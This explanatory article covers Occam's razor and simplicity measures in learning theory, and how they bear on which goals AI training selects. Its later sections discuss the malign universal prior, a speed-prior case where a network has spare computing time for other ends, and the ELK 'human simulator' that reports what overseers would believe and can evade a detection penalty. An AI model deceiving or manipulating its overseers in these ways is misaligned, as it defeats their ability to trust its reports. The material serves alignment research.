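# Occam's razor in debates about AI: simplicity and the goals that training selects

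## What Occam's razor says and how simplicity is measured

Occam's razor is the principle that one should prefer the simplest of the hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well. Philosophers and scientists have long used it to choose between theories, and since the 1960s computer scientists have turned it into exact rules for learning from data. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence now apply those rules to the question of which goals a trained AI system will end up with when several goals would have produced the same good behaviour in training. The meaning of "simple" varies across these uses.

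Every learner has to choose among rules that fit its data equally well, and Occam's razor is one way to choose. Suppose a spam filter uses three yes-or-no features of a message (unknown sender, link, attachment), which gives eight possible kinds of message, and it has received the correct label for five of them. Each of the other three kinds could be spam or not, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 different rules agree with every label so far. For any one of the unseen kinds, four of these rules classify it as spam and four do not, so the labels alone cannot determine how to classify it. Whatever leads the learner to choose one of the eight rules is its inductive bias, and a learner without one could not make predictions about the unseen kinds.

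A neural network is a function whose output depends on many adjustable parameters, or weights. Training by gradient descent starts from random weights and changes them in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the network's error on the training examples (or most raises its reward). Each setting of the weights defines a rule, and as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn explain in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (2026), many rules can fit the data perfectly but give different outputs for new cases. The training procedure must therefore select one of these rules, even if nobody has specified how.

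### Ockham, Punch and Chatton

Occam's razor is named after William of Ockham, an English Franciscan who died in 1347. *Ockham's Razor* (Sober, 2026) quotes a translation of his statement that "plurality should not be posited without necessity". Medieval philosophers already had a similar idea in Aristotle's maxim that nature does nothing in vain. The better-known Latin sentence, *entia non sunt multiplicanda praeter necessitatem* ("entities must not be multiplied beyond necessity"), appears nowhere in Ockham's texts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William of Ockham*. It goes back to John Punch, an Irish Franciscan, who in 1639 wrote *non sunt multiplicanda entia sine necessitate* in a commentary on Duns Scotus. Punch called it a common axiom and did not credit Ockham with it.

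Ockham himself advised against positing an entity unless self-evident reasoning, experience or Scripture supported it. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William of Ockham* stresses that a lack of such support never entitled anyone to deny that the entity exists. Sober makes the same distinction between a "razor of silence" and a "razor of denial", and denying that an entity exists needs a stronger argument than staying silent about it. The formal versions of the razor go beyond silence, since they assign a number to every hypothesis, including the ones they disfavour.

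Walter Chatton, who studied at Oxford at the same time as Ockham, answered him with the counter-principle that if three things are not enough to make a true statement true, one must posit a fourth, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Walter Chatton* (2006) points out that this rule is trivial by itself, because nobody objects to positing what is needed. The two men disagreed about what suffices, and a razor settles little until the parties agree on what the evidence requires. Chatton held time and motion fixed and concluded that certain relations between things must be real things themselves. Ockham replied that a statement can become true merely because something has moved or time has passed, without any new entity.

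Both were counting things in the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* uses the word "parsimony" only for this and separates it from "elegance", the number and conciseness of a theory's basic principles. Parsimony and elegance can conflict. Astronomers who postulated Neptune added a planet but kept the laws of celestial mechanics short. The measures that computer scientists use count symbols, so they are closer to elegance than to parsimony.

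### Kolmogorov complexity and the universal prior

The most general way to count symbols is to count the bits of a computer program. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object encoded as a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal computer output that string. A universal computer is one that can carry out any computation given the right program. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because there are too few short programs to produce most strings. There are fewer than 2^(n-10) programs shorter than n-10 bits, so fewer than one in 1,024 of the strings of n bits have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

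In 1964 Ray Solomonoff used program length to define a probability. If the computer is fed a program made of fair coin flips, a particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2^-n, and the universal prior gives each program this weight. A program 10 bits shorter than its rival gets 2^10 = 1,024 times the weight, and one 20 bits shorter gets about a million times. To predict the next bit of a sequence, one discards every program whose output contradicts the bits so far and adds up the weights of the rest. The probability that the next bit is 1 is the share of this total that belongs to programs whose next output is a 1. The method therefore uses every program that fits the data, not only the shortest. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, an introductory guide, describes this as Occam's razor combined with Epicurus's principle of keeping every explanation consistent with the data. Neth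 (2022) observes in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that adding up the weights favors both strings that have a short program and strings that have many programs.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, proves a limit on how much worse such a mixture can do than any predictor in it. Each time a predictor gives probability p to the outcome that then occurs, its loss is -log2 p bits, so confident mistakes produce large losses. On any sequence, however long, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of a predictor with weight w by at most -log2 w bits. For a weight of 2^-300, the excess is at most 300 bits. The limit holds because the mixture's probability for the whole sequence is at least w times the predictor's. The same proof works for any positive weights that sum to no more than one, even if they have nothing to do with simplicity.

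Neither Kolmogorov complexity nor the universal prior is computable. Suppose a program could calculate the complexity of any string. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. But that program might be only a few thousand bits long, so the string would have a complexity of a few thousand bits at most, which is a contradiction. One can still approximate the true value from above by running all programs in parallel and recording ever shorter ones that print the string; *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) classes Kolmogorov complexity as "limit computable" for this reason. However, one never knows whether the shortest program has been found.

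Any method that eventually learns every computable pattern must itself be uncomputable, so better engineering would not remove the obstacle. Sterkenburg's argument for this generalises one by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, and the predictor never learns it.

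### Dependence on the chosen language

Kolmogorov complexity also depends on which universal computer is used to define it. By the invariance theorem, the complexities that any two universal computers assign to a string differ by at most a constant that is the same for every string. This constant is roughly the length of a program that makes one computer imitate the other. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) takes the theorem to suggest that Kolmogorov complexity is an intrinsic property of a string. That is reasonable for very long strings, since a constant of 1,000 bits hardly matters when two complexities differ by a million bits.

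The choice of machine can matter a great deal in a finite case. Suppose hypothesis A is ten bits shorter than hypothesis B on one machine. Changing machines can lengthen A by up to c bits and shorten B by up to c bits, so a constant of six bits is enough to reverse the order. The constant comes from the length of a program that makes one machine imitate another, and such a program can easily be thousands of bits long.

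Neth gives the example of predicting the next digit after ten zeros. In an ordinary programming language, the program "print 0 for ever" is shorter than "print ten zeros, then print 1 for ever", because the second program needs a counter. But one can design a universal computer, which Neth calls "gruesome", on which the sequence that switches to 1 has the shorter program. The name alludes to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's predicate "grue", which applies to things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. "All emeralds are grue" fits every emerald observed so far as well as "all emeralds are green" does, and it looks contrived only to people whose language has a basic word for green.

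Defenders of the universal prior reply that with more and more data, the priors from different machines converge on the same predictions. Neth accepts this but points out that the result holds for the uncomputable priors, while the computable approximations that a person or a machine could actually use do not always converge. Neth therefore sees no way to guarantee both eventual agreement and a usable method. The reply also concerns the long run, whereas a claim about which of two rules a learner will adopt after a given amount of training concerns a finite case.

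### Minimum description length

Statisticians avoid uncomputability by replacing the universal computer with a more limited code that they can evaluate. Jorma Rissanen introduced minimum description length (MDL) in 1978. It is the rule of choosing the hypothesis that minimises the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis plus the number needed to state the data with its help.

Suppose 1,000 coin flips produce 900 heads. An efficient code uses -log2 p bits for an outcome of probability p. If the hypothesis is that the coin is fair, each flip takes one bit, for a total of 1,000. If the hypothesis is that heads have probability 0.9, each head takes 0.152 bits and each tail 3.32, for a total of about 469 (900 × 0.152 + 100 × 3.32). The message must also state the figure 0.9. Because 1,000 flips determine that figure only to within about one part in thirty, five bits are enough to state it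 (half of log2 1,000). This brings the total to 474 bits, compared with 1,000 for the fair coin. A hypothesis that lists every outcome would need 1,000 bits to state and none for the data, so it would be no shorter than the fair-coin description.

With 510 heads, however, the fitted coin would save only about 0.3 bits on the data and still take five to state, so MDL keeps the fair coin. MDL thus applies the razor by accepting an extra parameter only when it saves more bits on the data than it takes to state.

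How much an added parameter should have to improve the fit is disputed. Two widely used alternatives to MDL, the Bayesian and the Akaike information criteria, also subtract a penalty for complexity from a measure of fit. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, the Bayesian penalty is half the logarithm of the sample size per parameter, which for the coin is again about five bits, and Akaike's is a fixed amount per parameter, equivalent to 1.4 bits. Some philosophers argue that the two criteria don't really conflict, because Akaike's aims at accurate prediction and the Bayesian one at probable truth. Minimum message length, which Chris Wallace and David Boulton proposed in 1968, minimises the same kind of two-part sum as MDL. It takes its code lengths from a prior probability distribution that the user must state, whereas MDL looks for codes that perform well without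 one.

### The Occam bound and PAC-Bayes

None of this yet shows that a short hypothesis will predict well. The result that comes closest is the Occam bound. Fix a code for hypotheses before looking at the data, and draw m examples independently from one source. Then with probability at least 1-d, every hypothesis of k bits that fits all m examples perfectly has a true error, meaning its chance of misclassifying a fresh example from that source, of at most

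(k ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / m.

For a hypothesis of 100 bits, 10,000 examples and d = 0.05, the numerator is 69.3 + 3.0 = 72.3, and the bound is about 0.7%. At 1,000 bits, the bound rises to 7%. For a network whose weights take up 16 million bits, the formula gives a number above 1,000, which doesn't constrain the error rate because an error rate can't exceed 1.

The proof uses the fact that a hypothesis with a true error above e gets a single example right with probability below 1-e, and so fits m independent examples with probability below (1-e)^m, which is at most exp(-em). The proof then allows each k-bit hypothesis a share d × 2^-k of the total risk of being misled. These shares sum to at most d because the numbers 2^-k sum to at most one if no codeword is the beginning of another. Setting exp(-em) equal to d × 2^-k and solving for e gives the bound.

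The proof needs only that the code was fixed before the data arrived; otherwise one could give the shortest codeword to whichever hypothesis happened to fit. It does not assume that short hypotheses are likelier to be true, or that they are simple in any ordinary sense, so a code that gave its short codewords to contrived rules would come with the same guarantee. The guarantee holds because at most 2^k hypotheses can have descriptions of k bits or fewer, and when k is small, one of so few is unlikely to fit thousands of examples by luck. Sterkenburg and colleagues make the corresponding point about statistical learning theory in general, where the guarantees for small classes apply even to a class made up entirely of complicated rules.

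The guarantee is weaker when the fit to the training data is imperfect. The true error then exceeds the training error by at most the square root of (k ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / (2m). In the worked example, this bound is six percentage points, compared with 0.7 for a perfect fit.

PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") extend the idea from single hypotheses to probability distributions over them. The user fixes a prior distribution P before seeing the data and may choose any distribution Q afterwards. The bound limits the average error of hypotheses drawn from Q. It replaces the k ln 2 in the Occam bound with the Kullback-Leibler divergence of Q from P, which measures how far Q has moved from the prior. If Q puts everything on one hypothesis to which P gave probability 2^-k, the divergence is exactly k ln 2. The divergence can be much smaller when many hypotheses do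 equally well. Suppose each needs 1,000 bits to single out, but their combined prior probability is 1/1,024. Spreading Q over all of them in proportion to P gives a divergence of ten bits, compared with 1,000 for choosing just one.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

The Occam bound applies if a short hypothesis fits the examples, but it does not establish how often one will. The no-free-lunch theorems show that logic alone cannot determine this. In their simplest form, they state that every learner does equally well on unseen cases, averaged over all possible ways of labelling the examples.

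In the spam filter example, three kinds of message remain, with eight possible ways to label them. Whatever the filter predicts, it gets all three right under one labelling, two right under three labellings, one right under another three, and none right under the last, for an average of one and a half across the eight. A filter that prefers the simplest rule therefore has the same average as one that prefers the most convoluted rule. Sterkenburg concludes more generally that every learning algorithm must come with restrictive assumptions, which lead to success in some circumstances and failure in others.

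The theorems are consistent with the Occam bound, because the bound applies only when a short hypothesis fits the data, and in nearly all of the worlds they average over, none does. If coin flips decide the labels, the chance that some hypothesis of up to k bits fits m of them is at most 2^(k-m), which for 100 bits and 10,000 examples is 2^-9,900. One may also doubt that the average matters much, since counting all labellings as equally likely assumes that past cases carry no information about future ones, which is a strong assumption about the world.

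### Why prefer the simpler hypothesis?

One traditional justification is that the world is simple. Newton wrote that "Nature is pleased with simplicity", and he and many others traced this to God. Richard Swinburne treats it as an ultimate principle, knowable without experience, that simplicity is evidence for truth. If the world is simple, a prior that favours short hypotheses is the accurate one. The chief objection is that nobody has supported this claim independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that it can be hard to tell an a priori defence of simplicity from no defence at all, and an appeal to the past success of simple theories already assumes that the future will resemble the past. The claim also needs a language in which the world is supposed to be simple, and Goodman's emeralds show that the choice of language can change which hypothesis counts as simplest.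 Sober gives up the search for a global justification. He holds that parsimony is reasonable in a given field when particular facts about that field make it so, and that those facts may have nothing in common with the ones that matter elsewhere.

Statisticians offer a more modest defence, that a preference for simplicity guards against fitting noise. Measurements contain errors, and a curve flexible enough to pass through every point will fit the errors as well as the pattern, and so predict badly. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that this reasoning does not assume that the world is simple, which is an advantage over Swinburne's. The objection is that it justifies less than people think, because the theorems behind it concern the size of the class of rules from which a learner chooses. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual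 rule, on any of the usual definitions, to good prediction. This distinction matters for modern networks, which generalise well even though they are flexible enough to fit random labels. If two rules both fit every training example, as two candidate goals for an AI system might, the argument from noise gives no reason to expect the learner to end up with the shorter one.

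## Three cases where the simplest hypothesis is not the intended one

Even if a learner always chose the shortest description that fits its data, that description might not be the one that the people who set the task had in mind. Three theoretical arguments give reasons to doubt that it would be. They concern the predictions of the universal prior, the preferences behind a person's behaviour, and the answers an AI system gives about what it knows.

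### The malign universal prior

The universal prior weights programs by length, regardless of running time, so a short program can have a large weight even if it simulates an entire universe. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in the 2016 blog post *What does the universal prior actually look like?* that some of these universes would contain intelligent inhabitants with a motive to manipulate anyone who used the prior. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) explains the argument in more detail.

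In Christiano's example, people feed a camera's data to the universal prior and use its predictions to make economically important decisions. The intended hypothesis is a program that simulates our universe and prints what the camera records. The laws of physics may be short, but the program must also specify where in the universe the camera is and how to turn its physical state into bits.

A rival program could simulate a simpler universe and print the state of one small part of it at regular intervals. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. Xu estimates that the rules take about 6 bytes in the most favourable programming language, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life takes 8, and the instruction to read a cell takes 2, for a total of 16 bytes, or 128 bits. Xu's range for such universes is 10 to 1,000 bytes. The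 8-byte figure is a guess, since nobody has found a pattern that produces intelligent life.

Most programs of this kind print nonsense and are ruled out as soon as their output contradicts the camera data. But inhabitants with enough time might discover that their physics is simple and infer that their universe has weight in other people's universal priors. They could work out which cells a short program would probably read, simulate universes like ours, and set those cells to match the data from our camera. Their program would then fit all the evidence. When an important decision came up, the inhabitants could set the next bit to whatever would lead the decision-makers to do what the inhabitants wanted. The prior is "malign" if programs like this hold a large share of the remaining weight.

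Xu argues that a program can predict correctly up to some point and then go wrong without an instruction for when to switch, so it need not be longer for that reason than a program that is always right. It specifies only the laws, the starting pattern and the cell to read, and the switch results from what the inhabitants decide.

The argument therefore depends on which program is shorter. Both have to single out the camera. The intended program gives its location, while the inhabitants of the rival program identify it by reasoning. They need to consider only cameras whose data feed into an important decision, made with a version of the prior that favours their own universe. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use such a version, and that one decision in 1,000 is important enough. Together these restrictions would save the rival 30 to 40 bits.

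Some invented figures show how sensitive the result is. Suppose the intended program needs 500 bits for the laws and starting conditions and 300 for the camera, or 800 in total. The rival needs 600 bits for its universe, 60 for the cells to read and 100 for the inhabitants' choice among the remaining cameras, or 760 in total. The rival then has about a trillion (2^40) times the weight of the intended program. But if locating the camera took only 250 bits, the intended program would have 1,024 times the weight of the rival.

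Xu also compares the 10 to 1,000 bytes for an inhabited universe with the million or more bytes of observations that would show that someone is using the prior for an important decision. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a program can be far shorter than the data it prints. The relevant figure is the difference in length between the two programs, which Xu does not calculate.

Michael Cohen objected in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* (2021) that the inhabitants cannot observe what their program prints. The output has no effect inside their universe, so they cannot learn which cells the program reads, or whether a given state becomes a 0 or a 1. Cohen imagined a machine with 80 output instructions, each of three possible kinds, which leaves 3^80 possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty. Christiano replied that the inhabitants could put their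 message in many places at once and ignore the output rules they could not influence. He thought that a rule that happens to read a camera on Earth is much rarer than one that reads something a civilisation has deliberately made conspicuous. He added that a civilisation that made the attempt with a probability of only 1% would lose only about 7 bits of weight. Cohen doubted that agents with goals would randomise in this way, and the two did not agree.

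The damage would be limited, because by Sterkenburg's limit for mixtures of predictors, the prior's total loss can exceed that of an 800-bit intended program by at most 800 bits. Each time an outcome occurs that the prior gave a probability of 1/1,024, it uses up 10 of those bits, so the inhabitants could cause at most 80 errors of that size. However, they could save those errors for the most important decisions. The limit also assumes that some program generates the data. This may fail if people act on the predictions, because the data could then depend on the prior, which is uncomputable.

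Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) takes the argument more seriously than Wyeth had before. The universal prior includes no assumption that the predictor is a computer inside the world it predicts. It therefore gives no more weight to data from a decision-maker's camera than to data from the inside of a star, and a hypothesis that explains why the data come from a decision-maker has an advantage. But Wyeth notes that the other universe would have to be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early, because a late moment can take more bits to specify. It would also need enough computing power for the simulations, and its inhabitants would have to care a great deal about influencing other universes. Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument but guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

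It is doubtful that any of this applies to trained networks. Xu mentions that Christiano has made roughly the same argument about them. In a footnote to *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether training produces schemers, Joe Carlsmith notes that some people cite the malign prior in that debate, but he doubts that arguments about unbounded searches over all programs deserve much weight, if any. His doubt seems right for the argument in its original form. A network performs a limited number of operations for each output, so it cannot simulate a universe until life evolves. Training also produces a single network, whereas the universal prior combines every program. But a more general point could carry over, which is that a short rule can produce goal-directed behaviour nobody wrote into it.

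### The speed prior

An obvious response is to penalise running time. The name "speed prior" comes from a 2002 paper by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, and a common version of the penalty goes back to Leonid Levin. A program's score is its length in bits plus log2 of the number of steps it takes, so each doubling of the running time adds one bit, and a lower score means more weight. A program of 100 bits that takes 2^60 steps scores 160, and one of 130 bits that takes 2^20 steps scores 150. By length alone, the 100-bit program has 2^30 (about a billion) times the weight of the 130-bit program, but with the time penalty the 130-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of the 100-bit one.

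If a search runs all programs in parallel and gives each n-bit program a share 2^-n of the available steps, a program that needs t steps finishes after about 2^n × t steps in total. The base-2 logarithm of that total is n + log2 t, so this sum measures how long the search would take to find the program and run it.

If the inhabitants of a simulated universe needed 2^300 steps before they could print useful predictions, the speed prior would penalise their program by an extra 300 bits. But a program that simulates our own universe from the beginning would incur a similar penalty. The speed prior may therefore rank both programs below quick approximate rules that predict the camera's output without simulating a universe.

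Xu thinks a universe whose inhabitants evolve and compute very quickly could still dominate. Xu also reports an argument by Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, that a fast program can contain slow parts. A fast program for classifying images might search for a neural network that does it and then run that network. Searching specifically for a fast network could take longer overall, so the fastest complete program might use a slow one. That network would have spare computing time that it could use for something other than the task.

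### Inferring preferences from behaviour

The next problem does not depend on simulated universes, and a penalty on running time does not solve it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider a machine that infers what people want from what they do, a task called inverse reinforcement learning. Because people make systematic mistakes, the machine has to infer both a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already knows the person's policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation, so further observation cannot help.

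Suppose someone eats salad when rested and cake when tired. Most observers would conclude that this person wants to eat healthily but loses self-control when tired. At least three other combinations of planner and reward produce the same behaviour.

| Interpretation | Planner | Reward | What a helpful machine would serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Takes the best option when rested, gives in to temptation when tired | 1 for salad, 0 for cake | Salad every time |
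| Perfectly rational | Takes the option with the highest reward | 1 for salad when rested and cake when tired, otherwise 0 | Salad when rested, cake when tired |
| Perfectly anti-rational | Takes the option with the lowest reward | -1 for salad when rested and cake when tired, otherwise 0 | Cake when rested, salad when tired |
| No preferences | Produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything |

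Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three degenerate and prove that they are about as short as any combination can be. Suppose the shortest description of a real person's policy takes a million bits. Any planner and reward that produce this policy, plus a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward, also describe it, so no combination can be much shorter than a million bits. Each degenerate combination consists of the policy and a few fixed instructions, such as "take the option with the highest reward". If these fixed instructions take about 100 bits in total and the instruction to apply the planner takes about another 100, the degenerate combinations are at most about 200 bits longer than the shortest one possible. The proof requires a programming language in which such instructions are short. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that one could invent a language that expresses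 the intended combination in a single symbol.

Reversing the sign of the reward in the intended combination, and having the planner reverse it back, leaves the behaviour the same and adds only a few bits to the description. Simplicity therefore gives little reason to conclude that a person wants something rather than its exact opposite. The possible harm is large, because whatever the machine does, some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour makes its shortfall at least half as bad as the worst possible. Including running time in the measure of simplicity changes little, because the version without preferences takes about as long to run as the policy itself.

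The theorem does not show that the degenerate combinations are shorter than the intended one. If the intended planner and reward were the shortest way to produce the behaviour, the degenerate versions would be slightly longer, because they would have to contain the intended pair plus extra instructions. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore argue separately, but only as a conjecture, that the intended combination is far from the shortest. The intended combination would have to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what people will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about what is rational, which suggests that behaviour alone does not determine the answer. Despite a long search, nobody has found a simple procedure that extracts preferences from behaviour.

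These arguments may be too strong, because similar ones would imply that simplicity is useless in physics, and few people believe that. A physicist could replace the laws of nature with a single "law" that lists everything that ever happens, and the search for the true laws has also been long. The comparison shows that the intended combination could be very long and still be the shortest available. But rival physical laws usually predict different results for some experiment, whereas the combinations in the table all predict the same behavior for everything the person will ever do. They differ only about which actions are mistakes, and no prediction can test that.

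Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the machine needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to value or what counts as roughly rational. Many researchers assume that people choose better options more often and that their errors are random. This assumption is too strong because real biases are systematic, but a machine could start from it and learn the deviations from data. In *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong adds that the purpose of attributing preferences to people is to satisfy those preferences, not to predict behavior better. This helps explain why predictive simplicity does not single out the right preferences.

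Looking at how a person reaches a decision might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and believe, based on the cards, that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and believe, based on his confidence, that he has a stronger one. The two reward functions are exact opposites but lead to the same action. An observer could distinguish them by the steps of her reasoning, but only if the observer could tell which part of her brain represents her estimate of Bob's cards.

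### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Xu for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is also about the difficulty of working out what internal states represent. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A network called the predictor forecasts what the vault's cameras will show if the system takes certain actions. If a thief took the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the cameras, the forecast video would look normal, even though the predictor's internal state might contain the information that the diamond was gone. A second network, the reporter, receives this internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People train the reporter on cases where they are confident of the answer.

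Two different reporters would pass this training. A "direct translator" finds the predictor's information about the diamond and expresses it in human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the forecast video would believe and reports that. Their answers differ only when the person would be wrong, and people cannot knowingly supply correct labels for those cases.

One proposal is to penalise the reporter's length. The hope is that the direct translator will be shorter, because it only has to look up something the predictor has already worked out, while the human simulator has to include a model of how people think. ARC's counterexample is a predictor whose concepts differ from ours. If it represented the vault in terms of some unfamiliar physics, the translator would have to define "diamond" in those terms, and the definition could become longer as the predictor became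 more sophisticated. The model of human thinking would stay about the same length, so at some point the human simulator would be shorter and the penalty would favour it. Even if the translator's length could be limited to that of the predictor plus a model of human concepts, this limit could still be far above the length of the human simulator.

Another proposal is to penalise computation. The human simulator has to reconstruct a person's reasoning from the video for each question, while the translator can reuse the predictor's work. The counterexample is again a very large predictor, in which finding and combining the relevant information takes more steps than imitating a person's judgement. This case is less clear-cut, because a human simulator could keep using more computation to imitate people more accurately. If people used AI assistants to label the training cases, imitating them would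 also take more computation. But the penalty fails if the computation needed for translation grows faster than the computation needed for imitation. If the translator is both longer and slower than the human simulator, no combination of penalties on length and computation, including the speed prior, can favour it.

ARC has also considered penalising reporters that would work with many different predictors. A human simulator needs only the forecast video, so it could work with almost any predictor, whereas a translator depends on the details of one. ARC's *ELK prize results*, which discusses proposals from other researchers, gives a counterexample in which a human simulator first checks whether the predictor behaves as expected. It could then fail with every other predictor and so avoid the penalty. Some other proposals trained reporters on additional tasks that involve predicting people,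 in the hope of detecting a human simulator. ARC answered that the reporter could contain a disguised model of human thinking that did badly on those tasks.

ARC looks for the worst case. One researcher proposes a training strategy and another tries to describe a plausible situation in which it would fail, so the counterexamples show that the penalties can fail but not how often they would. Some experimental evidence is more encouraging. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes experiments on language models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. The researchers looked for the correct answers using linear probes, simple classifiers that compute a weighted sum of a network's internal activity. The best method closed 89% of the gap in performance between prompts where the model answered truthfully and prompts where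 it did not. A linear probe is about as short and fast as a reporter can be, so translation in this case was simple and took little computation. However, the researchers had planted the errors and already knew the right answers, while ARC's counterexamples concern predictors whose concepts people do not share.

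## Whether neural networks prefer simple functions

Nobody programs neural networks to prefer simple functions, so researchers have had to find out by experiment whether they do. Much of this work began with a puzzle in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016). They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one and trained standard image classifiers on the result. The networks learned the random labels perfectly, with the same settings that work for the true ones. They misclassified 90% of new images, the error rate for guessing among ten classes. Trained on the true labels, the same networks classify most new images correctly.

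A network can fit almost any random labelling, so the set of functions it can express is too large for the reasoning behind the Occam bound to explain its success with true labels. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the set of functions gradient descent can reach is also too large, since gradient descent did reach functions that fit random labels. Zhang and colleagues also switched off the usual techniques for discouraging complicated solutions, and the networks still did well on real images. A great many functions fit the true labels and most of them are useless on new images, yet training somehow selects good ones.

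### The map from parameters to functions

One explanation is that some functions correspond to far more settings of the weights than others. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) studies the map from each setting of the weights to the function the network computes.

A network with one input x, which is 0 or 1, and two parameters, w and b, can show how random parameters favor simple functions. It outputs 1 if wx + b is positive and 0 otherwise, so it can compute four functions: always 0, always 1, copy the input, and reverse the input. Drawing w and b independently from a standard normal distribution gives each constant function a probability of 3/8, and copying and reversing a probability of 1/8 each. The constant functions are more likely because the output depends on the sign of b when x is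 0 and on the sign of w + b when x is 1, and these signs usually match since both quantities contain b.

Valle Pérez and colleagues did the same with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so each function is a list of 128 zeros and ones, and there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) of them. They drew up to ten billion random settings of the weights, without any training, and counted how often each function came up. Some came up again and again, whereas almost certainly none would have come up twice if all functions were equally likely. A curve fitted to the frequencies gives the most common function a probability of about 1% and implies that the functions' probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation, because ten billion samples can show only about ten orders of magnitude directly.

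They calculated complexity with a Lempel-Ziv measure, which is related to the method behind zip files. It reads the 128 outputs in order and counts new patterns, so a list of zeros scores low and a random list scores high. All the common functions scored low. Other measures, such as the length of the shortest Boolean formula, gave similar results, although they differed in which regularities they detected. In a larger test, they sampled weights for a four-layer image network and recorded how it labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Labellings with fewer boundaries between classes near the images were again more probable.

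### What the bound proves

These results fit a bound from algorithmic information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(-aK(f) + b).

Here P(f) is the probability that random weights produce the function f, K(f) is an approximation to the Kolmogorov complexity of f, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f. If a is 1, each additional bit of complexity halves the upper bound on P(f).

The bound follows from a coding argument. In an efficient code, a function that comes up once in 1,000 random draws of the weights has a codeword of about ten bits. A program that contains a description of the network could go through all the settings of the weights, compute the probability of each function, construct the code and decode the word. The function can therefore be described in about ten bits plus the length of that program. So if the network itself is simple to describe, a function with no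 short description cannot have a high probability.

This argument uses almost nothing about neural networks, and one can object that the bound is nearly trivial because it limits probabilities only from above. If all 2^128 functions were equally likely, the bound would still hold, because no list of 128 outputs has a complexity much above 128 bits. It would also hold for a network that could compute only constants. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical argument shows what form a bias would take but does not prove that a map is biased. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) describes settings in which the bound remains true but the simplicity bias disappears and the probabilities approach equality. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) adds that the rigorous proof covers only true Kolmogorov complexity, and only functions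 that are complex enough, whereas the experiments use computable substitutes.

The evidence for a bias therefore comes from the sampling, and people sometimes conclude more from it than it supports. The functions that appear often in the samples are simple, but some simple functions may still be rare. The universal prior gives every short program substantial weight, and nobody has shown that networks do the same. "Copy the input" is a very short program even when the input is 100 bits long, but a fully connected network has to learn to copy each bit separately. Even in the one-input network, copying was only a third as likely as a constant output.

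In *Why AI works*, Fink (2026) offers a reason why a bias should exist, showing that repeatedly applying simple logical rules in a fully connected system produces an exponential bias towards simple outputs.

### What happens when the bias is weaker

Even if each simple function is more probable than each complex one, random weights may usually produce a complex function, because there are so many more complex functions. *A brief note on simplicity bias* stresses the difference between how probable each simple function is and how often random weights produce a simple one. The number of functions with a complexity of K bits roughly doubles with each additional bit, so for simple functions to be the usual result, the bias towards them has to be strong enough to cancel this growth.

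*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* tests whether it is. The experiment again used functions of seven yes-or-no inputs. The network had ten layers of 40 tanh units, a type for which a wider spread in the initial random weights weakens the simplicity bias. The researchers trained the network on 64 of the 128 input combinations until it made no errors, tested it on the other 64, and repeated this from 1,000 random starting points. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the 64 training examples, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the rest.

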